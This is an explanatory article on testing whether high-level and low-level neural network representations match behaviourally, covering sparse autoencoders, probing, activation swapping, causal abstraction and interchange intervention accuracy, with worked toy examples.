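# Testing whether high-level and low-level neural representations encode the same concepts behaviourally

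## What is compared and what counts as a behavioural match

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks compute internally. Researchers can inspect and change every number inside a network, but people can't understand a network by reading several billion numbers. So researchers describe it in higher-level terms, such as one part tracking the day of the week and another holding the sum of two inputs. Such a description is right only if the network's computation depends on what it describes. One way to check is to change the high-level representation, change the low-level representation that supposedly corresponds to it, and see whether the output changes in the same way.

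Brain scientists have long described a single system at several levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the neuroscientist David Marr's example of a cash register. At the top level, the machine performs addition. At the next level, it follows a procedure, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. At the bottom level, it is made of gears or silicon. All of these descriptions can be true at once, and the same procedure could run on different hardware.

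The question is whether a coarse description and a finer one carry the same concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise across contexts. It may be familiar, like "dog", or something people have no word for.

### Activations, directions and features

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then computes a vector of activations for each token at every layer.

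In a layer with three neurons, one input might produce the activations (3, 4, 1) and another (4, −3, 1). A direction is a line through this three-dimensional space, such as the one along v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying an input's activations by v entry by entry and adding the products gives how strongly the input activates that direction. The result is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the first input and 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 for the second. If v represents the concept "weekday", only the first input has it. The first neuron alone would be misleading, because its activation is higher on the second input. A subspace is the span of several directions. For example, v and (0, 0, 1) span a plane, and the first input lies in that plane at coordinates (5, 1).

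Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. Three dimensions allow only three mutually perpendicular directions, so any fourth must overlap with at least one of them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), the reading of a feature equals its true value plus interference from every other active feature, each contributing its own value times its overlap with the first. In the example, a fourth direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) gives a reading of 3.2 on the first input, even if v and (0, 0, 1) fully account for that input. Such interference is manageable if few features are active at a time.

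A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation vector a as a weighted sum of dictionary entries,

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b,

where the dictionary has many more entries than the layer has neurons and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights z, which pushes most of them to zero. A dictionary containing v and (0, 0, 1) could rewrite (3, 4, 1) as 5 times the one plus 1 times the other, with every other entry silent.

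Many different dictionaries can do about equally well on this objective, so a low training error does not show that the entries are variables the network itself uses. Papers differ on whether a "feature" must be causally relevant. Barez and colleagues require it, while *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls any subspace a feature and leaves its meaning to be determined by experiment. The looser definition is safer before the experiment has been run, and under it a feature is only a candidate representation of a concept.

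### What "high-level" can refer to

Papers use "high-level" for at least three different things, and the tests for them differ.

A high-level representation can be a variable in a stated algorithm. A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers correctly. It might first add two of them to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then add the third. Under this hypothesis, some hidden state in the network plays the role of S1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this with the study of weather or an economy, where many "microvariables" combine into a few "macrovariables". But concepts in neural networks usually spread over overlapping sets of neurons, so one cannot simply sort the neurons into groups and name each group after a concept.

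"High-level" can also mean a broad feature that covers narrower ones, as "day of the week" covers "Sunday" and "Monday". In this case, both the broad and narrower features may be entries in SAE dictionaries. The broad feature may be inactive even when a narrower one is active. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to fire because a narrower one has absorbed its direction.

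Finally, it can mean a summary that the network gathers in one place. Vision transformers split an image into patches, with one token for each, and add a CLS token that collects information about the whole image. The final layer takes its answer from this token. Information may also collect at a later layer or at the last token of a sentence.

When the high-level representation is a variable in an algorithm written on paper, the algorithm supplies the prediction and the experimenter intervenes only on the network. When it is a broad feature or a summary, both representations are in a network, so the experimenter can change each one and compare the measured effects.

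### Why similar geometry and readability fall short

Two representations have similar geometry when inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a standard method in neuroscience, measures this by tabulating how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs in each representation, then correlating the two tables.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) examined how loosely the geometry of a network's hidden layer constrains what the network does. In their basic case, an input matrix W₁ and a readout matrix W₂ turn an input x into a hidden representation W₁x and an output W₂W₁x. If W₁ is replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the Qs cancel and every output stays the same. The hidden representation becomes QW₁x, which can change its geometry so much that Braun and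 colleagues could choose a solution whose hidden activations draw an elephant. They also made the hidden activations of a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits draw two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image. It is even easier to keep the geometry and change the function, because only the readout has to change.

Geometry can still be useful. Among the solutions Braun and colleagues studied, the task determined the similarity table for those most robust to noise in the weights. But relying on this result requires a reason to think that the network being tested has one of these robust solutions.

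Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. This sounds like the opposite of the previous claim, mostly because they define the terms differently. They count two representations as similar when each holds all the information about the input that the other holds, and as functionally similar when ideal predictors could do a task equally well from either. Neither definition requires the network's own later layers to use that information.

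The same gap exists for readability. A concept is readable from a representation if a probe, usually a linear classifier trained on activations, can predict it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with interventions in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count shapes on a grid. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, yet transplanting that token from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one had no effect until the final layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the tokens lying on the shapes, but transplanting one of these tokens could flip the answer. In the last layers, probes read the count well from the same tokens, but transplanting them had no effect.

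One model and 20 pairs of images are too little evidence to generalize the layer-by-layer pattern to other networks. But one clear case is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. The experimenter adds the probe, and the network may have no mechanism of its own for reading that information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models, where the SAE features that best align with a truth probe need not be the ones that drive the model's answers.

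### The definition of a behavioural match

A behavioural match is defined for a specified set of inputs, class of paired interventions, output measure and tolerance. A high-level and a low-level representation match if, for every input and every pair of interventions, changing one representation gives the same value of the output measure as making the corresponding change to the other, within the tolerance. In practice, researchers usually report how often or how closely this holds.

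"Behavioural" has a different meaning here than in Barez and colleagues' term "behavioural interpretability", which refers to work that treats the network as a black box and looks only at inputs and outputs. Here, the experimenter changes the network's hidden states and judges the match by the resulting outputs. Agreement on ordinary inputs is much weaker evidence than agreement after these changes. According to the Stanford AI Lab tutorial, a network can get every ordinary answer right and still depart from the algorithm's predictions when someone intervenes on its hidden states.

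The definition has four blanks to fill in, and a claimed match means little until someone has filled them.

- **Inputs.** Joshi and colleagues give the case of sentiment and topic. If every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, no test on those data can tell a sentiment variable from a topic variable.
- **Interventions.** The same authors compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them reveals no difference, and a magnet reveals it at once. Two representations may likewise look identical when the experimenter deletes each of them and come apart under a finer change.
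- **Output measure.** If the measure is only the network's top answer, a large shift in confidence can go unseen. A difference in logits, the raw scores that a network gives to candidate answers, would catch it. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in the field, lists among the common assumptions of swapping experiments that the measure reflects the property of interest.
- **Tolerance.** Two top answers are either the same or not, but two logit differences will almost never be exactly equal. The experimenter has to say how far apart they may lie and still count as a match: 2.9 against 3, perhaps, but not 2 against 3.

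### Ablation, steering and swapping

Common interventions test different claims about necessity and sufficiency. A representation is necessary for a behaviour on a given set of inputs if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if putting it in place produces the behaviour.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution. In the three-neuron example, ablating v turns (3, 4, 1) into (0, 0, 1). If the behaviour disappears, the feature was necessary on the tested inputs. If the behaviour survives, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may have compensated for the loss. Ablation can also test sufficiency. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, zeroed every component except the proposed ones and checked whether the behaviour remained. Zero is only one possible replacement value, however, and the feature may never take it in normal running.

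Steering adds to a feature. Adding 2v turns (3, 4, 1) into (4.2, 5.6, 1), and if more weekday-like text follows, the direction is sufficient to produce it in that context. But the addition may bypass whatever normally produces the feature. It may also activate a correlated feature, and its effects vary with the layer, the strength and the prompts, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns. Joshi and colleagues say that steering finds a "control handle", and that it takes further evidence to call the handle the model's representation of honesty or refusal. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

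Activation swapping, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, runs the network on a base input while setting one part to the value it takes on a source input. In the adding network, the base [1, 3, 5] gives 9, with an intermediate sum S1 of 4. On the source [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9. If the source's S1 replaces the base's, the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. If the experimenter swaps the matching hidden state and the network also outputs 14, that is one piece of evidence for the pairing. Swapping has an advantage over zeroing or pushing because the network really produced the swapped-in value. The combination may still be new. For example, moving the v-component of (3, 4, 1) into (4, −3, 1) gives (7, 1, 1), a vector that perhaps no input produces.

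The direction of a swap matters. Suppose a clean prompt shows the behaviour and a corrupted one does not. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state suffices to restore the behaviour, and copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needed it. Zhao scores the restoring swap by the share of the gap that it closes,

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

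If the logit difference is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after the swap, the score is 3/4. A score near 1 does not show that the behaviour can arise only through this state, since other components may restore it equally well. It also does not guarantee that the unmodified network produces the behaviour through this state, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) stresses.

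Researchers disagree about how much ablation can prove about necessity. Zhao takes it to suggest that a component is necessary on the tested distribution. Joshi and colleagues hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input, and that it requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. This requirement is fair, and it is easier to meet in networks than in brains or economies because one can rerun the same prompt without directly changing anything else. But the rerun does not determine which value should represent the component's absence, so a claim of necessity should specify the replacement value as well as the inputs.

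### The order of work

The experimenter first decides what information the high-level representation may leave out. For example, S1 records the sum 9 but not whether it came from 4 + 5 or 2 + 7. Before seeing any results, the experimenter writes this decision down as an abstraction map, the rule that assigns each low-level state its high-level state. Otherwise, they could too easily excuse a mismatch by later calling the difference irrelevant.

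The experimenter next chooses the intervention, the inputs, the output measure and the tolerance. These choices come before the search for the counterpart in the network because the search needs a target. The experimenter keeps some inputs out of the search and scores the pairing on those. Scores are rarely perfect, so the experimenter then checks whether the failures are scattered or concentrated in one kind of input, where the two representations do differ. The last step is to check for errors in both directions. A score can be misleadingly high because the intervention worked through a route that the network never uses on its own, or misleadingly low because a swap pushed the activations to values they never normally take.

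## Deciding what the high-level representation may leave out

A high-level representation is useful because it omits detail. S1, for example, omits which two numbers went into the sum. Omitted detail therefore counts against a match only if it affects something the high-level description covers.

For example, a smaller network might receive two numbers, a and b, each 0, 1 or 2, and output 1 if a + b is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. One hidden neuron might hold a and another b, while the high-level description has a single intermediate variable, S = a + b.

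### The abstraction map and the commuting condition

In this network, the abstraction map, usually written τ, turns the neuron values (2, 1) and (1, 2) into S = 3. It reduces nine pairs of neuron values to five values of S and leaves the inputs and the output unchanged.

A second map, ω, translates interventions. For example, setting the two neurons to (2, 1) counts as setting S to 3. Some low-level interventions have no translation. Setting only the first neuron to 2 does not determine S, which could still be 2, 3 or 4. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of calories, computed as 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. Fixing a dish's carbohydrate at 5 grams does not fix its calories.

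The high-level description is an abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same place. One route is to intervene on the network, let it run and summarise the result with τ. The other is to translate the intervention with ω, apply it to the high-level model and let that run. In symbols, the condition is

τ(Lᵢ) = H_ω(i)

for every low-level intervention i that ω can translate. Lᵢ is the complete state of the network after the intervention, and H_ω(i) is the complete state of the high-level model after the translated one. Mathematicians say that the two operations, intervening and summarising, commute. For example, suppose the input is (0, 1) and the experimenter sets the neurons to (2, 1). The network outputs 1. In the high-level model S becomes 3, which is at least 3, so the output is also 1. In practice, experimenters usually run this test with interchange interventions.

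A description can commute without being useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself under the identity map. Useful descriptions are much coarser and still commute. Researchers can reach them in stages because abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues define it, is transitive. If one description abstracts the network and a second abstracts the first, the second also abstracts the network.

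### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Suppose an abstraction map sorts low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and ignores the rest. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such map is a combination of three operations.

- **Dropping variables**, or marginalisation, removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects.
- **Merging variables** treats several variables as one, whose value is the list of their values. This loses no values, but the high-level model can no longer change one member of the group alone.
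- **Merging values** treats different values of one variable as the same. The philosopher Stephen Yablo's example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that a crimson target caused the peck, because the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too. "Red" is the right grain for explaining this bird.

They illustrate all three on a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden neurons:

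y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₃ = x₁ + x₂

The output is half the sum of the three neurons y₁, y₂ and y₃. For the inputs 5 and 3, the neurons are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Dropping y₃ makes the output ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂). Merging y₁ and y₂ gives a single variable, whose value in this example is (2, 0). Merging that variable's values then leaves only whether x₁ is larger than x₂. The high-level model returns x₁ if it is and x₂ if not.

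A person might write the program this way, and it gives the right answer for every input, but it fails under intervention. Take the base input (1, 7) and insert the pair (y₁, y₂) = (2, 0) from the source (5, 3). The network outputs ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5. The same intervention sets the high-level model's value to "the first number is larger", so it returns the first number, 1. With the source (9, 1), which has the same high-level value, the network outputs 8. Geiger and colleagues present the three-step result as an abstraction of the network, but that holds only if the interventions are limited to the inputs.

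The network uses how far apart the two numbers are, not which is larger. A different merge preserves this distance by replacing the pair with its sum y₁ + y₂, so that (2, 0) and (0, 2) both count as a distance of 2. Inserting either pair into the network on the base (1, 7) gives an output of 5. A high-level model that adds the distance to x₁ + x₂ and halves the result also outputs 5. Both summaries of the pair look reasonable on paper, and testing on ordinary inputs does not distinguish them.

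Merging variables is more complicated in real networks. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that if many neurons do similar work and so fall into groups, an algorithm can recover a valid high-level model without a human proposing one first. Where concepts overlap on the same neurons, Geiger and colleagues change coordinates before coarsening. In their example, two hidden neurons store two binary inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so the input (1, 0) appears as roughly (0.94, −0.34) and neither neuron holds either input on its own. Rotating back loses no information and gives two coordinates that hold one input each. The experimenter can then drop or merge these coordinates as if they were neurons.

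### When two states may count as the same

The failed merge in the maximum network violated what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. If τ gives two low-level states the same high-level value, so that τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then each high-level variable must come out the same whether the low-level mechanisms beneath it start from v₁ or v₂, for every setting of the background factors. The two states may still affect individual neurons differently, as long as τ discards that difference too.

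Their example is a toy model of cholesterol. Each person has high or low LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and high or low HDL, which lowers it. The risk is 0.9 for someone with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 for everyone else. A researcher might code high as 1 and low as 0, and summarise the two as total cholesterol, LDL + HDL. But a total of 1 covers both people with only high LDL, whose risk is 0.9, and people with only high HDL, whose risk is 0.1. No high-level model can assign one risk to a total of 1 and be right about both groups. The difference, LDL − HDL, works because it only merges people who are high in both with people who are low in both, and their risk is the same.

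For models with finitely many values and no feedback loops, Xia and Bareinboim prove that a fully matching high-level model exists exactly when the low-level model, or one equivalent to it, meets the condition. A violation can therefore rule out every algorithm over the proposed variables, not just the one tested.

A test can also fail because the algorithm is wrong, even when the map is valid. In another of their examples, patients may take two doses of a drug, and the summary "treated" means that they took both. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug helps only them. Among patients who take both doses, 85% recover, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A high-level model that uses 85% as the effect of treatment matches every observed frequency but incorrectly predicts the result of the intervention. Summarizing the two doses as "treated" is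 still valid, and the same variables support a correct model.

After finding a mismatch, an experimenter can tell these cases apart by inserting two low-level states with the same summary into the same base run. If the high-level results differ from each other, the map has merged states that need to be kept separate. If they match each other but not the prediction, the algorithm needs changing.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) extends causal abstraction theory to summaries that merge states with different effects. Its "projected abstractions" give causal questions about such a summary a definite meaning, which makes total cholesterol a usable variable for some purposes. The merged states still have different effects, so the method does not support a claim that the summary and the detailed description match case by case.

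### Which information a summary needs to keep

Which distinctions a summary keeps matters more than how much information it keeps. This is easy to see when we measure information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question holds one bit if both answers are equally likely. In general, a variable whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on holds −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ bits.

In the threshold network, let a and b be independent and uniform on 0, 1 and 2. Then S takes the values 0 to 4 with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and has an entropy of 2.20 bits. The summary "S is at least 3" is true a third of the time and has an entropy of 0.92 bits. It discards more than half the information in S but still completely determines the output, even when the experimenter sets the value of S.

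The parity of S, whether it is odd or even, holds slightly more information, 0.99 bits, but learning it removes only 0.07 of the 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the output. The output is 1 in half of cases when S is odd and in a fifth of cases when S is even.

The first summary, "S is at least 3", fails if we add a second output that is 1 when S is exactly 4. It merges S = 3 with S = 4, which now have different effects, so setting it to true no longer has a definite result. The coarsest summary that works for both outputs has three values: at most 2, exactly 3 and exactly 4.

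| Summary | Bits kept | Bits about the first output (of 0.92) | Bits about the second output (of 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S itself | 2.20 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| S is at least 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Parity of S | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| At most 2, exactly 3 or exactly 4 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The summary became inadequate when the second output was added because the description had to cover more, although the network's representation of S had not changed. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries for answering a given set of queries, so it is good or bad only relative to those queries. Millidge measures how much an abstraction "leaks" by comparing the true answer to a query with the answer one would guess from the summary alone, assuming as little as possible beyond it. In the example, "S is at least 3" leaks nothing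 on the first output and 0.31 bits on average on the second. If a query has the same answer for every input, every abstraction is perfect for it. A test whose output measure hardly varies is close to this case, so passing it is weak evidence for the abstraction.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of outputs. Parity predicts the first output perfectly on the five input pairs where S is 2 or 3, because the output is 0 when S is 2 and 1 when S is 3. Swaps among these inputs would also fit a parity hypothesis. An experimenter who tested only these inputs, which are near the threshold, could conclude that the network computes parity.

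The same dependence affects scores for partial matches. Geiger and colleagues' graded version of the commuting condition requires a measure of how close the two results are, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic such as the average. Suppose someone uses "S is at least 3" to predict the second output. The best rule is to always answer 0. This rule is right 89% of the time if the inserted values of S come from inputs drawn uniformly, but 67% of the time if they come only from inputs with S at least 3. The summary does not distinguish 3 from 4 in either test. Some researchers score the worst case instead of the average, and the summary fails by that standard.

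Information theory describes what a concept preserves, but *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) notes that the theory describes little of how the concept is organised internally, so even a complete account in bits is limited.

### Part of the network exactly or all of it roughly

Researchers can simplify a network by explaining part of it fully or all of it loosely. Jenner (2022), in the forum post *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, compares these options to a chapter of a book and a summary of the whole book. The chapter gives part of the text word for word and leaves the rest open, while the summary constrains the whole book a little without fixing the wording anywhere. In mathematical terms, the chapter is a subset and the summary is a quotient, which is the set formed by treating some elements of the original set as equivalent.

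In interpretability, a subset explanation typically predicts the network's exact behaviour on some inputs. Jenner's example is the work on how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to complete a certain kind of sentence. A quotient explanation predicts some properties of the output on many inputs. An example is the account that early layers of image classifiers detect curves and edges, and later layers combine these into more complicated features. In the threshold network, explaining only the inputs with a = 2 gives a subset explanation, in which S is 2 + b and the first output is 1 whenever b is at least 1. Replacing S with "S is at least 3" for all nine inputs gives a quotient explanation.

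The two approaches overlap when the subset covers everything or the quotient is very fine. Jenner puts the reverse-engineered algorithm for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) in this overlap, because it explains nearly everything its small network does. The approaches can also support each other, since studying a few neurons closely can provide evidence for or against a rough account of the whole network.

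A commenter on the post reversed the comparison, arguing that a small part of a network is a simple filter that can apply to many inputs, while a broad high-level model holds only within some domain, a subset of inputs. This seems right, so the labels don't reliably show what a given explanation covers. Most high-level descriptions both restrict the inputs and leave out detail in the outputs. The experimenter has to state both limits, because a mismatch outside the chosen inputs requires a different response from a mismatch in a detail that τ leaves out.

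### When a summary translates between two descriptions

The conditions so far concern one network and one summary of it. A related question is whether two descriptions with different internal variables must have some variable in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer it for probabilistic models. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing the variable directly. They call a latent natural over two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

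- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Everything they have in common goes through the latent.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are almost independent.

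Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it is a function of Bob's because information present in both X₁ and X₂ must pass through any latent that mediates between them. Conversely, if Alice can be sure, her latent must be a function of X₁ alone, because Bob could use X₁ as his latent (X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂). He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ alone as well. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

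The result still holds approximately when the two conditions have small errors. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first batch's majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

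*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* shows that if a latent containing random noise meets a weaker form of the conditions, there is also a natural latent that is a function of the observed quantities. The original proof had an invalid step, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. The result is useful for building an abstraction map, which must give the same output for the same input. It also suggests a way to search data for candidates, by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

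Natural latents are seriously limited as a test of high-level representations, partly because they may not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same quantity and are independent given that quantity. The sum S in the threshold network is a good high-level variable, but it is not natural over the neurons holding a and b. If a is 1, S can still be 1, 2 or 3, so redundancy fails. If S is known to be 2, learning that a is 0 reveals that b is 2, so mediation fails too. The guarantee also depends on the two models agreeing in their predictions. Approximate agreement is not enough, because models whose predictions differ only slightly can have natural latents that differ by much more.

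Mediation and redundancy are facts about probabilities, and they do not determine what happens when someone changes the latent. A natural latent shared by two descriptions is a good candidate for a common concept, but the experimenter still has to change it to find out whether the effects are the same in both.

### Loss in the description and loss in the network

"S is at least 3" omits the exact sum because a person chose to describe the network that way, but the network may still encode it. Language models retain nearly all the information in their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models give different texts different internal representations, both before and after training. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two texts that shared a representation, and wrote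 an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the hidden activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) applies the result to GPT-2, where the last layer's states across all positions determine the input and the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently.

Two representations can differ and still be so close that a little noise would make one look like the other. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, tested how well the detail in a representation survives noise. They recorded the activations that each of 64 photographs produced at a given layer of an image model, and added random noise to those activations. They then searched for an image whose activations were as close as possible to the noisy ones, and compared it with the original photograph. They did the same with 64 passages of text in language models.

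They measured distance as 1 minus the correlation, so 0 means a perfect linear match and 1 means no correlation. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could move the activations by 0.7 and still recover the picture to within 0.1. They defined a photograph's "representation size" at a layer as the furthest its activations can move before the recovered picture is more than 0.1 from the original. For VGG19 the average size was 0.81 in the first block of layers, 0.78 in the second, 0.73 in the third, 0.40 in the fourth and 0.11 in the fifth. Part of this robustness comes from the reconstruction method, which favours natural-looking images and so removes some of the noise. When they applied the method directly to noisy pixels, without the classifier, the size was 0.32.

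Fine detail remains robustly recoverable well into the network, through layers that supposedly compute abstract features. The evidence is weak for the fourth block, where results varied widely between photographs, and the fifth block tolerated less noise than the raw pixels did. Among language models, recovery was nearly perfect from the lower layers of BERT and one of the OPT models even after a large displacement, but much poorer in GPT-2, though still above chance. The GPT-2 result does not conflict with the proof that GPT-2 gives every text its own representation, because the proof concerns exact activations without noise.

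Onoo and colleagues conclude that abstraction need not discard the details of the input, and propose defining what activations represent as whatever someone can recover from them. This definition is too broad for a behavioural test because the network's later layers may not use that information. A probe's accuracy is not enough for the same reason.

Detail can therefore be lost in the description or in the network itself. If a layer holds S exactly and a researcher describes it as "S is at least 3", the description leaves out 1.28 bits that the layer still holds. If the next layer is a single neuron that computes max(0, S − 2), its values for the five sums are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the network has lost the differences between 0, 1 and 2, and no method can recover them from that neuron. The difference between 3 and 4 remains, and whether it matters depends on what the following layers do with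 it.

Activations retain details that the high-level representation omits, so a swap copies those details into the base run along with the concept. Suppose an experimenter tests "S is at least 3" and every source input that meets this condition has S = 3. Even if every swap comes out as predicted, the experimenter won't know whether S = 4 has the same effect. The source inputs need to vary in the details that the abstraction map ignores.

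## Testing a stated high-level variable by swapping activations

The adding network example used a single swap to test a variable of a stated algorithm. A proper test repeats the swap over many pairs of inputs and counts how often the algorithm's prediction is right.

### The procedure

A multiple-choice question is a good example because the variable is easy to separate from the answer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses a prompt containing the statement that coconuts are brown, a question about their colour, and four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the right answer is C. The test has seven steps.

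1. **Write the algorithm.** Find the option that fits the question, record its position, and output the label at that position.
2. **Choose the variable.** Here it is the position, which is 2 for the coconut question.
3. **Propose a location**, such as a subspace of the activations at the last token in layer 17.
4. **Draw base and source inputs.** The coconut question is the base. The source is another question, with labels K, B, Q and D, whose correct option comes fourth.
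5. **Predict the output.** In the algorithm, setting the position to 4 and leaving the rest of the base alone gives the coconut question's fourth label, A.
6. **Swap.** Run the network on the source and save its activation at the proposed location. Then run it on the base with the saved activation in place.
7. **Compare** the network's output with the prediction.

The predicted answer, A, differs from both the base's answer (C) and the source's (D). If the network outputs A, the swap must have changed the output, and it can't have simply carried over the source's finished answer.

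Experimenters usually keep only inputs that the network answers correctly. If the network wrongly picks the third option on the source, a swap that works perfectly will move a 3 into the base run and count as a failure. Filtering avoids this problem but limits the conclusion to inputs the network gets right. Muratore and Mathis instead take the prediction from the network's own answer to the source, right or wrong. This makes sense because the test is about the value the network holds, which may be wrong.

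### The score

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ N(x; L ← x′) = H(x; V ← x′) ]

The sum runs over every pair (x, x′) in the test set D, where x is the base and x′ the source. N(x; L ← x′) is the network's output on x when location L takes the value it has on x′. H(x; V ← x′) is the algorithm's output on x when variable V takes the value it has on x′. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in networks, lets the definition of agreement depend on the task, so it need not be strict equality.

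The formula uses only the algorithm's output, so, as Muratore and Mathis point out, the score does not test the algorithm's other variables or its mechanisms. Two algorithms that make the same predictions for every swap of V therefore get the same score, even if they differ elsewhere. Testing another step of the algorithm requires swapping another variable.

### All 81 pairs in the threshold network

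The threshold network outputs 1 if a + b is at least 3. Suppose its first layer has neurons for a and b, its second layer has a neuron for a + b, and the output depends only on the a + b neuron. The high-level variable T is true when the sum is at least 3, and the algorithm outputs 1 when T is true.

The nine inputs form 81 ordered pairs of base and source, including each input paired with itself. Because T determines the output, the predicted output for every pair is the source's output.

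Swapping the sum neuron matches the prediction on all 81 pairs. Swapping the neuron for a, which is the wrong location, still matches on 57. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 2), for example, the algorithm predicts 1, but the network adds the source's a to the base's b, gets 2 and outputs 0. When the source's a is 0, the prediction and the network's output are both always 0, so all 27 pairs match. When the source's a is 1, the prediction is 1 only if the source's b is 2, and the network outputs 1 only if the base's b is 2, so 15 of the 27 pairs match. Similar reasoning gives another 15 matches when the source's a is 2.

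| Neuron swapped | All 81 pairs | 45 pairs with equal outputs | 36 pairs with different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a + b | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Holds a | 57 | 39 | 18 |
| Has no effect on the output | 45 | 45 | 0 |

A score of 57 out of 81, or 70%, is modest, because a neuron with no effect gets 56%. On the 36 pairs where base and source have different outputs, the neuron for a is right half the time.

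A perfect score doesn't show that only one location carries T. Swapping both first-layer neurons together also matches on all 81 pairs, because together they determine the sum. A perfect score also doesn't show that the sum neuron carries only T, and in fact this neuron holds the exact sum.

### Choosing pairs and baselines

Pairs where the algorithm predicts a changed output test a variable hardest, so their score should appear separately. The other pairs can reveal side effects, as when the neuron for *a* fails on six of the 45 pairs where the output should not change. In larger tests, experimenters can build such pairs deliberately. For example, if a location encodes only a city's continent, swapping its activations should change the answer to a question about the continent but not the answer to one about the local language.

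The threshold network is a poor test bed in one respect, because its predicted output always equals the source's output, so swapping an entire layer passes the test. Where possible, the experimenter should include pairs whose predicted output differs from both inputs' own answers. Examples are the coconut question and the adding network, where the prediction is 14 and the inputs' own answers are 9 and 15.

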